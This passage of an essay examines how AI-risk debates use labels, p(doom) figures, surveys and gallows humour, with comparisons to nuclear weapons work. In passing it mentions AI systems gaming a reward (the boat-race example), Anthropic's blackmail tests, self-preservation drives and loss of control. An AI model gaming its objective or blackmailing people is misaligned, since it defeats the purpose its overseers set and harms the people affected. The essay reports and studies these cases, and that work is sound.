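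| e/acc | Pseudonymous Twitter users, including Beff Jezos and bayeslord, in 2022 | Supporters, who add it to their usernames | Ordinary optimism about technology, dislike of regulation, and willingness to let machines succeed humans |
| TESCREAL | The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in 2023 | Almost nobody, though the investor Marc Andreessen put it in his Twitter profile | Seven movements, including some whose members oppose one another |

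The name "e/acc" parodies effective altruism, and "decel" is more insulting because it sounds like "incel". Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adapted the joke name for a position between the two camps. He called it "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful about those that could be used to attack them.

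TESCREAL, the most ambitious of the labels, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*). Roughly, transhumanism is the wish to improve human beings with technology, extropianism is an optimistic 1990s version of that wish, singularitarianism is the expectation that machines will soon transform the world, and rationalism refers to the LessWrong community. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in membership and history, that some of their ideas descend from eugenics, and that together they explain why people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine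 with broad human-level abilities or better.

The movements grouped under the label TESCREAL do overlap, and that overlap matters to the history of Silicon Valley. But the label is a poor guide to what a person wants done about AI, because it can cover both someone who wants to stop AI and someone who wants to build it as fast as possible. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics say the label conflates distinct ideas, while others say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Even people who use the label acknowledge that they don't know how far AI developers endorse the ideas it covers.

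Bristow and colleagues focus more on a simpler division, between "Ethics" and "Alignment". In the caricature, the Ethics camp cares about discrimination and corporate power and regards talk of powerful AI as hype, while the Alignment camp cares only about extinction and regards the problem as technical. People in the Ethics camp have called fear of extinction a fetish and pseudo-religious, and people in the Alignment camp have dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue". Even the polite terms are partisan. Calling discrimination a "short-term" problem suggests that people who work on it are short-sighted, and reserving "safety" for extinction suggests that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software isn't a safety problem.

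### Laughter in the briefing room

At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted an essay that Yudkowsky had just published in *Time*. Doocy said an expert believed that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this didn't sound good. Reporters laughed, and Jean-Pierre complimented him on his delivery before saying that the government had a process for dealing with AI's risks.

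The clip doesn't prove that nobody in power was listening, though people who fear AI have shared it as proof, because Doocy's question was funny. He followed a prediction of human extinction with a comic understatement, and the reporters could have laughed at the wording while taking the danger seriously. But a reporter asking about a nuclear threat would probably not have phrased the question as a joke. The joke let Doocy raise the prediction without seeming to believe it.

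Two months later, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2026 some officials raise the subject themselves and treat it seriously. In a Senate speech in early December, Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged a pause and a ban on superintelligence (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026). In China, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival (Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, November 2026). Neither represents the position of a whole government, and Sanders's proposed ban has not become law.

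### How p(doom) became a statistic

Mathematicians write P(A) for the probability of an event A, so "p(doom)" looks like a technical term. It began as a half-serious joke on forums such as LessWrong, where users liked to put numbers on their beliefs. The joke was to use tidy notation for an event as vague and terrible as doom.

In December 2023 Kevin Roose, who had explained the shoggoth to readers of *The New York Times*, reported that p(doom) had become a common icebreaker in San Francisco. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told him hers was about 15%. Journalists now report people's figures much as they do economists' forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at below 1%.

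These two figures are so far apart that the men must disagree about something. Smaller gaps can arise just because people interpret the question differently. Suppose a woman believes there is an 80% chance that people will build advanced AI this century, a 25% chance that they will lose control of it if they build it, and a 50% chance that everyone will die if they lose control. Suppose also that she sees no other way for AI to cause extinction. She can truthfully give at least three answers when asked for her p(doom).

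| What she takes the question to mean | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 10% |
| If people build advanced AI this century, will it cause extinction? | 0.25 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Will people lose control of advanced AI this century? | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |

If a newspaper printed one researcher's p(doom) of 20% next to a colleague's 10%, the two would seem to disagree, even if they held exactly the same views.

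The reverse can also happen. Suppose a man thinks there is only a 20% chance of advanced AI this century, but that people would certainly lose control of it and would then have a 50% chance of going extinct. His probability of extinction is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, which is also 10%. The two seem to agree, but if somebody builds advanced AI, her figure rises to 12.5% and his rises to 50%. A single number hides this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build it.

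A rough number can reveal disagreements that vague wording hides. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two AI researchers who both call extinction "a real risk" may disagree just as widely. If one says 2% and the other says 60%, they can at least see that they disagree.

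Critics reply that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. People can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but they can't check p(doom) this way because extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to do the checking. Bristow and colleagues say that people across the spectrum of opinion have called the term subjective, alarmist and unscientific, and that some who worry about extinction have urged others to stop using it. They praise these worried critics as "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on a point where listeners expect them to disagree.

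The criticism is fair when someone presents a bare number as a finding. It is less convincing when people use the number to start discussing the separate steps, as in the example. But p(doom) works best as an icebreaker when people leave those steps out. Few people at a party ask for the conditional probabilities behind an answer like "90%", but they still learn roughly where the speaker stands.

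### Do researchers fit the camps?

Three studies of what researchers and other prominent speakers think suggest that people who understand AI mostly don't divide into doomers and accelerationists the way they do in jokes.

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion that look a little like the camps in the memes. People in one cluster tended to see AI as a controllable tool, think others overstate the catastrophic risks, and believe that people can always switch off a badly behaved system. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

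About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it, but neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes such a person. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which someone who took the label "decel" seriously would presumably believe.

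Field also found that many respondents didn't share the insiders' vocabulary. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation is weak (−0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave respondents short passages about the risks, their opinions barely changed. The respondents may also not be typical, because only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the few safety researchers among them came from a fellowship that Field also belonged to.

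The largest of the three studies is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

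Karanam, who sorted the survey answers, contrasts them in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with the "probabilities of doom" that prominent people casually cite. Karanam adds that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because other researchers wrote about controlling future AI. The survey put those answers in separate categories, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Even if no answer fell into more than one category, these and existential risk would total only 12%.

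Respondents named only their greatest worry, though. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about losing a job next year. In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, from 2023, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. That figure doesn't contradict the 3.4%, because the two surveys used different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities, as the earlier survey did, treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a good reason not to read the 40% as a forecast, but the figure is still evidence that many researchers don't rule out catastrophe.

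About half the researchers in the London survey thought AGI was inevitable, and their answers fit the memes particularly badly. They were more likely than the other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Different people in the group may hold these two views, but both are more common among researchers who expect the technology to work. All these answers date from 2024 or earlier, before AI systems began proving famous conjectures, so researchers might answer differently now.

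In the third study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests have included many prominent people in the field. They sorted the premises into types, such as claims about present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the underlying disagreements. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values.

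LeCun and Yampolskiy give very different figures for p(doom), but both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks people will be able to recover from mistakes. He expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, with each person's AI assistant blocking manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks the first serious mistake could be the last. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that never had a bug, even while it was rewriting itself. The labels "doomer" and "decel" obscure this disagreement about how machines will behave by making it sound like a difference in temperament or loyalty.

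The method has limits. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but language models also decided where the arguments clashed, which is harder. A single podcast host chose all the guests, who may not represent the critics who care most about discrimination and corporate power. Bristow and colleagues think those critics do differ from the safety camp partly in values, because they give priority to people who are already disadvantaged, while the safety camp tends to count everyone equally, including future generations.

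Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which new evidence is much less likely to settle. There were signs of this by 2024. Bristow and colleagues consulted many people in both camps for a paper meant to reduce hostility between them, but decided not to thank anyone by name because the topic was too sensitive.

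## Why people who work near catastrophe joke about it

Jokes that show which camp someone belongs to are mostly about other people, but some AI researchers also joke about the harm their own work might do, as surgeons, pathologists and accident investigators do about theirs. This is gallows humour, or joking about death or disaster by people who face it or work near it. There are two rival accounts of its effect. One is that it dulls people's sense of danger, because someone who laughs at a hazard every day gets used to it and stops asking whether the work should go ahead. The other is that it lets people say what they can't say in official language, so jokes may be the only way anyone mentions the dead during a working day.

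A laboratory manager should worry when staff joke about killing everyone if the first account is right, but should worry more when they stop if the second is. Much of the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because people have worked near catastrophe there for more than eighty years and several researchers have spent a long time listening to them.

### Fermi's bets before the Trinity test

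The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Heavy rain the night before left the organisers unsure whether they could go ahead. According to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, the physicist Enrico Fermi began offering bets on whether the explosion would set the air on fire and, if it did, whether the whole world would go or it would "merely destroy New Mexico".

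The joke referred to a question Edward Teller had raised in 1942, when he asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who went on to head the bomb project's theoretical division, did the calculation and found this incredibly unlikely. Other physicists later repeated the calculation in more detail. In an interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger either and offered the bet "just to relieve the tension". On the day of the test, Bethe was worried that a part he had helped to design would fail.

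General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, found Fermi's offer annoying at the time. He later decided that Fermi had meant it to calm people's nerves, and that it had worked. His recollection appears in Slashdot's *What Eyewitnesses Remembered About the World's First Atomic Bomb Explosion in 1945* (2025), which reprints part of an oral history by Garrett Graff.

Part of the joke is that nobody could collect on a bet that the world would end, because the winner would be dead, along with the person who owed the money. A physicist who thought ignition had a 10% chance had no more reason to bet on it than one who thought it impossible, so we can't infer from the bets what anyone believed. The scientists also had a pool on the size of the explosion, and those guesses are more informative. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the government's wartime research, recorded them in the National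 Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. They ranged from zero to the equivalent of 18,000 tons of TNT, with perhaps one at 50,000. Conant's own figure was 4,400, though he never joined the pool.

Conant's notes also contain some evidence against the idea that joking dulls fear. He expected a quick flash, but the light seemed to last for seconds, and he first thought that the burning of the atmosphere, "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier", had happened. The joke hadn't removed the idea from his mind and may even have kept it there. The physicist Emilio Segrè also recalled his terror that the air would catch fire, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. This fits well with Warren and McGraw's theory that humour needs a violation that seems harmless. Fermi and Bethe were sure that the atmosphere was safe, so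 they could enjoy the joke in a way that Conant and Segrè perhaps couldn't.

The historian Alex Wellerstein is more cautious about the bets. He writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Fermi "reportedly" took them and that people understood them as a joke. He also points out that the physicists' written conclusions were less confident than Bethe's memory of them. In a 1946 paper, Teller and his co-authors argued that the reaction would cool faster than it could spread, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory finally showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

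People now tell the Trinity story as a lesson about AI. The website of CSET, a Georgetown research centre, carries a version from Jason Matheny, then its director. Matheny said that by one account Fermi put the chance of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10%, and that physicists did the calculations only after the test. Bethe's account contradicts the second claim, since he did his own calculation in 1942. The 10% may be the wager, misremembered as an estimate, but this is a guess. The accurate story would have better supported Matheny's point that people should assess the risks of new technologies before using them, because the physicists did assess this risk before the test.

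### How Cohn learned to talk about nuclear war

The case for the dulling account comes mainly from Carol Cohn. In 1984 she attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy with 47 other college teachers, then spent a year among the experts at a university defence centre. She wanted to find out how sane, well-meaning men could plan for nuclear war. Her 1987 article, *Slick 'ems, Glick 'ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, takes its title from their slang.

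Some of the language was euphemism, such as "collateral damage" for dead people, but much of it was playful. Submarine crews called the compartment that held their missiles "the Christmas tree farm". An officer grinned and asked visitors whether they wanted to put a hand through a hole and "pat the missile". The president was supposed to direct a nuclear war from an aircraft called NEACP, which everyone pronounced "Kneecap". The name was mocking because few of them believed that the president would reach the aircraft in time or that its radios would still work, but they kept using the plan. Cohn concluded that making fun of a concept lets people keep working with it when they might otherwise reject it.

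Cohn treated the changes in her own thinking as evidence. She found the slang fun to speak, and the longer she stayed, the less nuclear war frightened her. When she first asked questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their vocabulary, which included "sub-holocaust engagements", they gave her long and informative answers. But their vocabulary did not include the word "peace". The closest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. Eventually she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

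An argument she quotes shows how this way of thinking leaves out the damage from nuclear explosions. In it, two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If the first country fires everything, it destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the other country still has 500. Strategists would say the attacker has ended up worse off, because they count only the missiles and not the 1,000 nuclear bombs that have just exploded in the other country.

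Cohn's account is one person's experience, and jokes were only part of what changed her. She gives more weight to the abstract terms, the effort of learning them, and the habit of seeing a war from the position of those who would launch it. Larkin's *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025) gives Cohn's account some support. Larkin read Cohn as a student, entered the same field and got used to its language anyway. She has caught herself feeling frustrated with newcomers who recoil from the jargon and hang back in discussions, though she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response.

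Neither Cohn nor Larkin shows that the language changed a decision about nuclear weapons. Larkin lists that as a question for future research. Cohn suspected that the experts' reasoning mostly served to justify decisions that other people had made for different reasons. If she was right, the slang could have numbed the people who used it without much effect on policy.

### "Makers of baby rattles"

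The sociologist Lynn Eden thought war planners' jokes expressed more than numbness. Her *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (2020) draws on interviews with the people who wrote the war plans, from the last years of the Cold War. Most were military officers who worked three storeys underground near Omaha, Nebraska, in offices informally called the "mole hole".

For each class of target, the planners had to reach a required probability of a particular level of damage. They multiplied the chance that a warhead would arrive and explode by the chance that it would then do the damage. With made-up figures of 80% and 90%, one warhead has a 72% chance of success. If the goal is 90%, the planner adds a second warhead, which raises the chance to about 92%, assuming the two succeed or fail independently. The formula didn't include civilian deaths. An official told Eden that reading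 the plans had been overwhelming at first, but people who work on targeting for long enough have to stop thinking about what carrying out a plan would mean.

In conversation, planners called their targets "ping pong balls", "tennis shoe factories" and "makers of baby rattles". One officer used these names to explain how much choice his instructions gave him. If he had to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to play ping-pong, there might be only one or two paddle factories, and he would have to hit them. If he had to attack toy production, he could choose from many factories, hitting the makers of baby rattles and leaving some of the others. Another officer said planners sometimes noticed that a weapon would also damage something they hadn't aimed at. If their instructions allowed it, they added it to the plan and said things like "this will make Soviet [children] very unhappy".

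Eden thinks these jokes both distance the planners from war and acknowledge what it would destroy. Nobody would waste a warhead on a rattle factory, so the names let the speaker and the listener feel that they aren't discussing a real war. But rattles belong to babies, who never appear in the official target categories. Eden considers this second meaning much more important. She thinks the planners were admitting that a war would destroy far more than the plans accounted for, and showing one another that they were decent people who knew it.

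Secrecy may explain part of this, since the officers presumably couldn't tell Eden what the real targets were and needed a harmless example. But it doesn't explain why they chose things that children play with, or why they joked about the children's feelings.

Eden includes humour among five things that made it possible for the officers to plan a nuclear war, along with their belief in deterrence and the harm dissent could do to a military career. By her account, the officers acknowledged the dead in their jokes, and joking also helped them get on with the work. A planner can joke about the babies, feel better for having mentioned them, and finish the calculation. The two accounts of gallows humour are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem, because one is mainly about a joke's content and the other is about what happens afterwards.

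### A meltdown with water guns

The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent almost three years among nuclear experts in Finland, where the joking took place away from work. In Nautilus, he describes the yearly Summer Games, where nuclear professionals under 35 eat, drink, use the sauna and compete outdoors. One year they pretended a beach ball was a melting reactor and cooled it with water guns. In another event, they played terrorists and used a slingshot to attack a box with a reactor painted on it.

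At the 2013 games, a large candle inside a glass container stood for a melting reactor inside its containment building. Players had to cool it from about 16 feet away, using a bucket of water and five spoons. One team threw the whole bucketful and broke the glass. The imaginary reactor shut down, but the team had destroyed the structure meant to contain radioactive material. An engineer would see the joke at once, because the team had achieved the stated goal but defeated its purpose, much like the program in Krakovna's list that collected points without finishing the boat race.

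An organiser told Ialenti that people treated nuclear risks playfully at the games because they treated them sternly every day at work. That explanation doesn't quite match either account. The young engineers didn't need jokes to raise a forbidden subject, since preventing meltdowns was their job. Their joking was also less likely to dull them than Cohn's slang was, because they didn't have to use the games' language at work, such as calling a reactor a beach ball. Ialenti thinks the games raised morale and that dark humour often comes from people who care a great deal about their work. He may well be right, but his evidence is what he saw and what participants told him, and he doesn't measure whether people who attended worked more safely.

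American weapons scientists combined dark humour with a lack of fear. MIT News reports that the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the Livermore laboratory, found that its scientists didn't fear the weapons they created. The humour might have helped calm them, but it's at least as likely that people who were frightened of nuclear weapons didn't apply for the job.

### What scientists write and what they mean

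Gilbert and Mulkay's study of scientists offers a way to work out what a joke reveals about official language. They had noticed that scientists describe their research in two ways. In published papers, scientists barely mention themselves and present their results as following from correct procedure. In conversation, they talk about luck, ambition, friendship and equipment that happened to be available. Scientists usually keep these two styles apart, but humour usually depends on incongruity, so Gilbert and Mulkay expected scientists' jokes to put the two side by side. They used jokes to check what they had concluded from interviews.

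*Joking apart*, a chapter on the results, describes a list found pinned to a laboratory notice-board. The list has one column of phrases from scientific papers and another of their translations. Four research groups later provided similar copies.

| What he wrote | What he meant |
|---|---|
| "Accidentally strained during mounting" | "Dropped on the floor" |
| "Typical results are shown" | "The best results are shown" |
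| "Correct within an order of magnitude" | "Wrong" |
| "It is generally believed that" | "A couple of other guys think so too" |

Gilbert and Mulkay warn against reading the list as a confession. Scientists use the formal version on some occasions and the informal version on others, depending on the audience. A researcher who tells friends that an experiment worked by sheer luck may be exaggerating too. The same caution applies to an AI laboratory employee's joke about ending the world.

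One of their interviews shows how little a joke may commit people to. A scientist they call Hargreaves complained that some people in the field interpreted all the data to fit their own theories, then added in an ironic voice that those were of course "the other guys, not us". Everyone laughed, Hargreaves went back to criticising the others, and the interviewers changed the subject. Hargreaves had hinted that the group's own work might be biased, but nobody had to do anything about it, and Hargreaves could have said it was only a joke if anyone had pursued the point.

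### The end of the world and great companies

Sam Altman made the best-known joke by the head of an AI laboratory in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In an on-stage interview at a conference held by Airbnb, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) collected his most striking remarks from the interview, and Galef (2015) quotes this one from that article in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*.

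Gilbert and Mulkay's method works well on this sentence. The first half is a warning about the end of the world, and the second half is a pitch for investment opportunities. A speaker would normally include only one of these, depending on whether the aim was to discuss catastrophe or raise money. The phrase "in the meantime" connects them by making extinction sound like mainly a matter of timing.

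Altman also stated the danger seriously, so he wasn't using the joke to say something forbidden. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces two essays from that year, the first of which explains why people should be afraid of machine intelligence. In the joke, he also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since a person can expect AI to be catastrophic and still expect to benefit from it first. An audience that has laughed at this conflict may be less likely to ask the speaker what he plans to do about it, though one can't tell from a quotation whether that happened in the room.

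Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* explains that people now usually share Altman's remark without its second half, which removes the joke and leaves a flat prediction. Many readers will assume he said it as head of OpenAI. The article restores the date and the ending, but says the remark only acknowledged a tension and wasn't a forecast. That comes close to saying "only joking" on Altman's behalf. But "probably" is a word forecasters use, and his essays from the same year suggest he meant at least some of it.

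### Paperclips from a rival

The paperclip maximizer has also inspired a practical joke. *Rival Prank* (Harikrishnan, 2023) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that an Anthropic employee sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's spiral logo to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The prank implied that OpenAI's approach to safety could end in human extinction.

This fits the second account better than the first, since an employee could hardly put that accusation in an official letter from one company to another. But it is an odd case of gallows humour, because the sender was joking about the danger of another company's work. Anthropic builds the same kind of system, so the paperclips would have made just as much sense in its own lobby. OpenAI's staff could have taken them as a sincere warning or as a taunt from a competitor.

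Harikrishnan's headline names Anthropic as the sender of the custom paperclips, but the article attributes the prank to one employee. The story therefore doesn't show that the prank was company policy.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Eden's officers had good reasons to keep their doubts to themselves. A full military career takes at least 20 years, and questioning the plans could end one early. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, talk about their fears in public. In July 2025, Altman discussed his anxieties about AI with the podcaster Theo Von (Fortune, 2025), and executives had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A joke about extinction at an AI company may therefore reveal nothing that its chief executive hasn't already said publicly. Jokes about deadlines, money or a particular weak safety test might reveal more, because a company has stronger reasons to keep those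 subjects private.

The planners in Omaha also agreed about what a nuclear warhead does to a city. AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all, so someone who jokes about paperclips may be frightened or making fun of people who are. Fermi's bets are a closer match, since they were also about a disaster that might have been impossible. But physicists could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, and nobody can do the same for whether people will lose control of AI. People who give their p(doom) as an icebreaker therefore can't be as confident as Bethe was that the probability is zero.

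Nuclear planners could also tell themselves that their plans existed so that nobody would ever carry them out, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. Eden hears the same reassurance in the talk of toy factories. People at an AI company don't have this reassurance, because they expect customers to use what they build, though they can still hope that it won't cause a catastrophe.

AI companies also differ from war planners in that they compete for customers. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco describing its AI as "The one without all the drama". According to Fortune (2026), many people took this as a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. By February 2026 the rivalry had reached Super Bowl advertising. Neither account of gallows humour explains a joke that a company pays to display, since its main purpose is to sell a product. The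 paperclips fall between such an advertisement and a planner's joke, and an outsider can't tell which they are closer to.

### What joking does to a laboratory's decisions

None of these stories shows whether joking makes a laboratory more careful or less. The Trinity test went ahead after Fermi's bets, but it would almost certainly have gone ahead without them. Comparing people who joke with people who don't wouldn't answer the question either, because the most worried people may also joke the most. If they reported more hazards than their colleagues, the reason could be their worry rather than their joking.

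An experiment could test whether joking about hazards dulls people's sense of danger or makes awkward subjects easier to raise. Researchers could ask engineers to review the same description of a planned AI release containing several known hazards. Before the review, a colleague would joke about one of the hazards to a randomly chosen half of the engineers and mention it neutrally to the rest. If joking dulls the sense of danger, the engineers who heard the joke should report fewer hazards or be readier to approve the release. If it makes awkward subjects easier to raise, they should report more of the hazards that would embarrass a manager.

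A study inside a real laboratory would take longer. An observer would have to record who joked about a hazard, who was present and whether anyone followed up, much as Burns's students recorded the setting of each joke they collected. The observer would also need to know what the laboratory later decided, which companies may not want to share. Managers can already ask a colleague who jokes about a hazard whether the joke points to a real problem, which Hargreaves's interviewers didn't ask.

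## What is known about effects on public opinion

The public is easier to study than a laboratory, because researchers can recruit thousands of people and randomly assign what each one reads. Several teams have done this with articles and headlines about AI. Other researchers have collected memes and jokes about AI, which shows what people share but not how it affects those who see it. None of the experiments described here used a meme about AI risk, so their results apply to memes like the masked shoggoth only by analogy.

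### What people put into memes about AI

*Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives* notes that scholars have paid memes about AI comparatively little attention. The researchers sorted 560 Imgflip memes by topic and read four groups closely: AI takeover, generative AI, art, and AI's effects on society. Most repeated the usual images of AI. The researchers also say that humour flattens disagreement. They call this "dormant agonism", which seems to mean that a disagreement is present but nobody pursues it. A made-up example is a robot with glowing eyes, captioned "Me thanking ChatGPT so it spares me". Someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who finds that fear ridiculous can both share this meme without having to argue.

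A meme that repeats a familiar idea gives viewers little reason to change their minds, but many such memes could make the idea seem normal. The researchers think memes can reinforce dominant meanings through repetition, though they didn't test this on viewers. Imgflip users tend to add captions to ready-made pictures, which probably favours familiar ideas. The drawings that circulate on LessWrong may be more unusual, but they reach far fewer people.

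### The case for ridicule

The Serbian ethnographers Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026) argue in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery* that ridicule can express more realistic AI risks than fear does. They gathered articles about AI wiping out humanity as examples of fear, and jokes about AI making mistakes as examples of ridicule. The jokes came from Facebook, Instagram and lists of the funniest "AI fails", and about fifty remained after they removed repeats.

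Some of the jokes were about AI mistakes, such as ChatGPT identifying a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek as the Mona Lisa. Others came from people who tried to trick a chatbot. One used a Serbian song lyric about a man who wandered all night and got drunk ("pa se napio"). Dividing the words differently gives "pas Enapio", a dog called Enapio. A user asked ChatGPT what breed Enapio was, and ChatGPT replied that the dog was a mongrel. Other jokes made fun of people who had trusted AI too much, including an American lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

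The ethnographers use a theory by the philosopher Noël Carroll to explain how one technology can be both frightening and funny. A horror-film monster is dangerous and also violates the categories people use to sort the world; a zombie, for example, is both alive and dead. An intelligent machine similarly blurs the line between minds and objects. If it stops seeming dangerous, only the confusion of categories remains, and people laugh. This resembles Warren and McGraw's theory of benign violations, and it would explain why someone might buy a soft-toy shoggoth.

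Trifunović and colleagues conclude that ridicule helps society control the risks of AI because it spreads quickly, comes from people who have used the tools, and warns others about what the tools get wrong. Laughter can also turn back into justified fear when people realise how many organisations rely on the technology they mock. The jokes about misplaced trust best support this argument because they describe real damage. The lawyer's case was thrown out, and two American newspapers embarrassed themselves by recommending summer books that didn't exist.

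The comparison between fear and ridicule is weaker, because the ethnographers looked for fear only in articles about extinction and for humour only in examples of AI errors. If they had collected jokes about robot uprisings and serious articles about wrongful arrests, fear would have seemed the more realistic reaction. Jokes about an AI takeover aren't rare, since they formed one of the four main groups in the Imgflip study.

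The ethnographers also didn't measure how the jokes affected anyone. Someone who laughs at a chatbot's recipe for spaghetti with petrol may check the next recipe more carefully, but may also decide that something so stupid can't be a threat, which is the reaction Sarkar worries about. Trifunović and colleagues value the jokes for casting doubt on claims about AI's great potential. That view was easier to defend in 2024 and 2025, when they collected the material, than it is now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures. Harms that have already happened are realistic, but they don't show how likely a different and larger harm is.

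### Humanlike wording and articles about danger

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether descriptions of AI change what people think of it. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages from three published articles. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

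Critics have long argued that humanlike wording leads people to overestimate AI. In one study, most participants read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited these articles into two versions, one with humanlike wording and one with plain wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

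Another 97 people read about the dangers of AI in articles taken from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests.

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of an effect means the data are five times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. By the convention they follow, a factor below 3 is inconclusive and one above 10 is strong evidence.

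Humanlike wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

The articles about danger changed people's answers. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where lower is less favourable. The Bayes factor of 147,324 means this change is almost certainly real, but it was only a tenth of the scale's range. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

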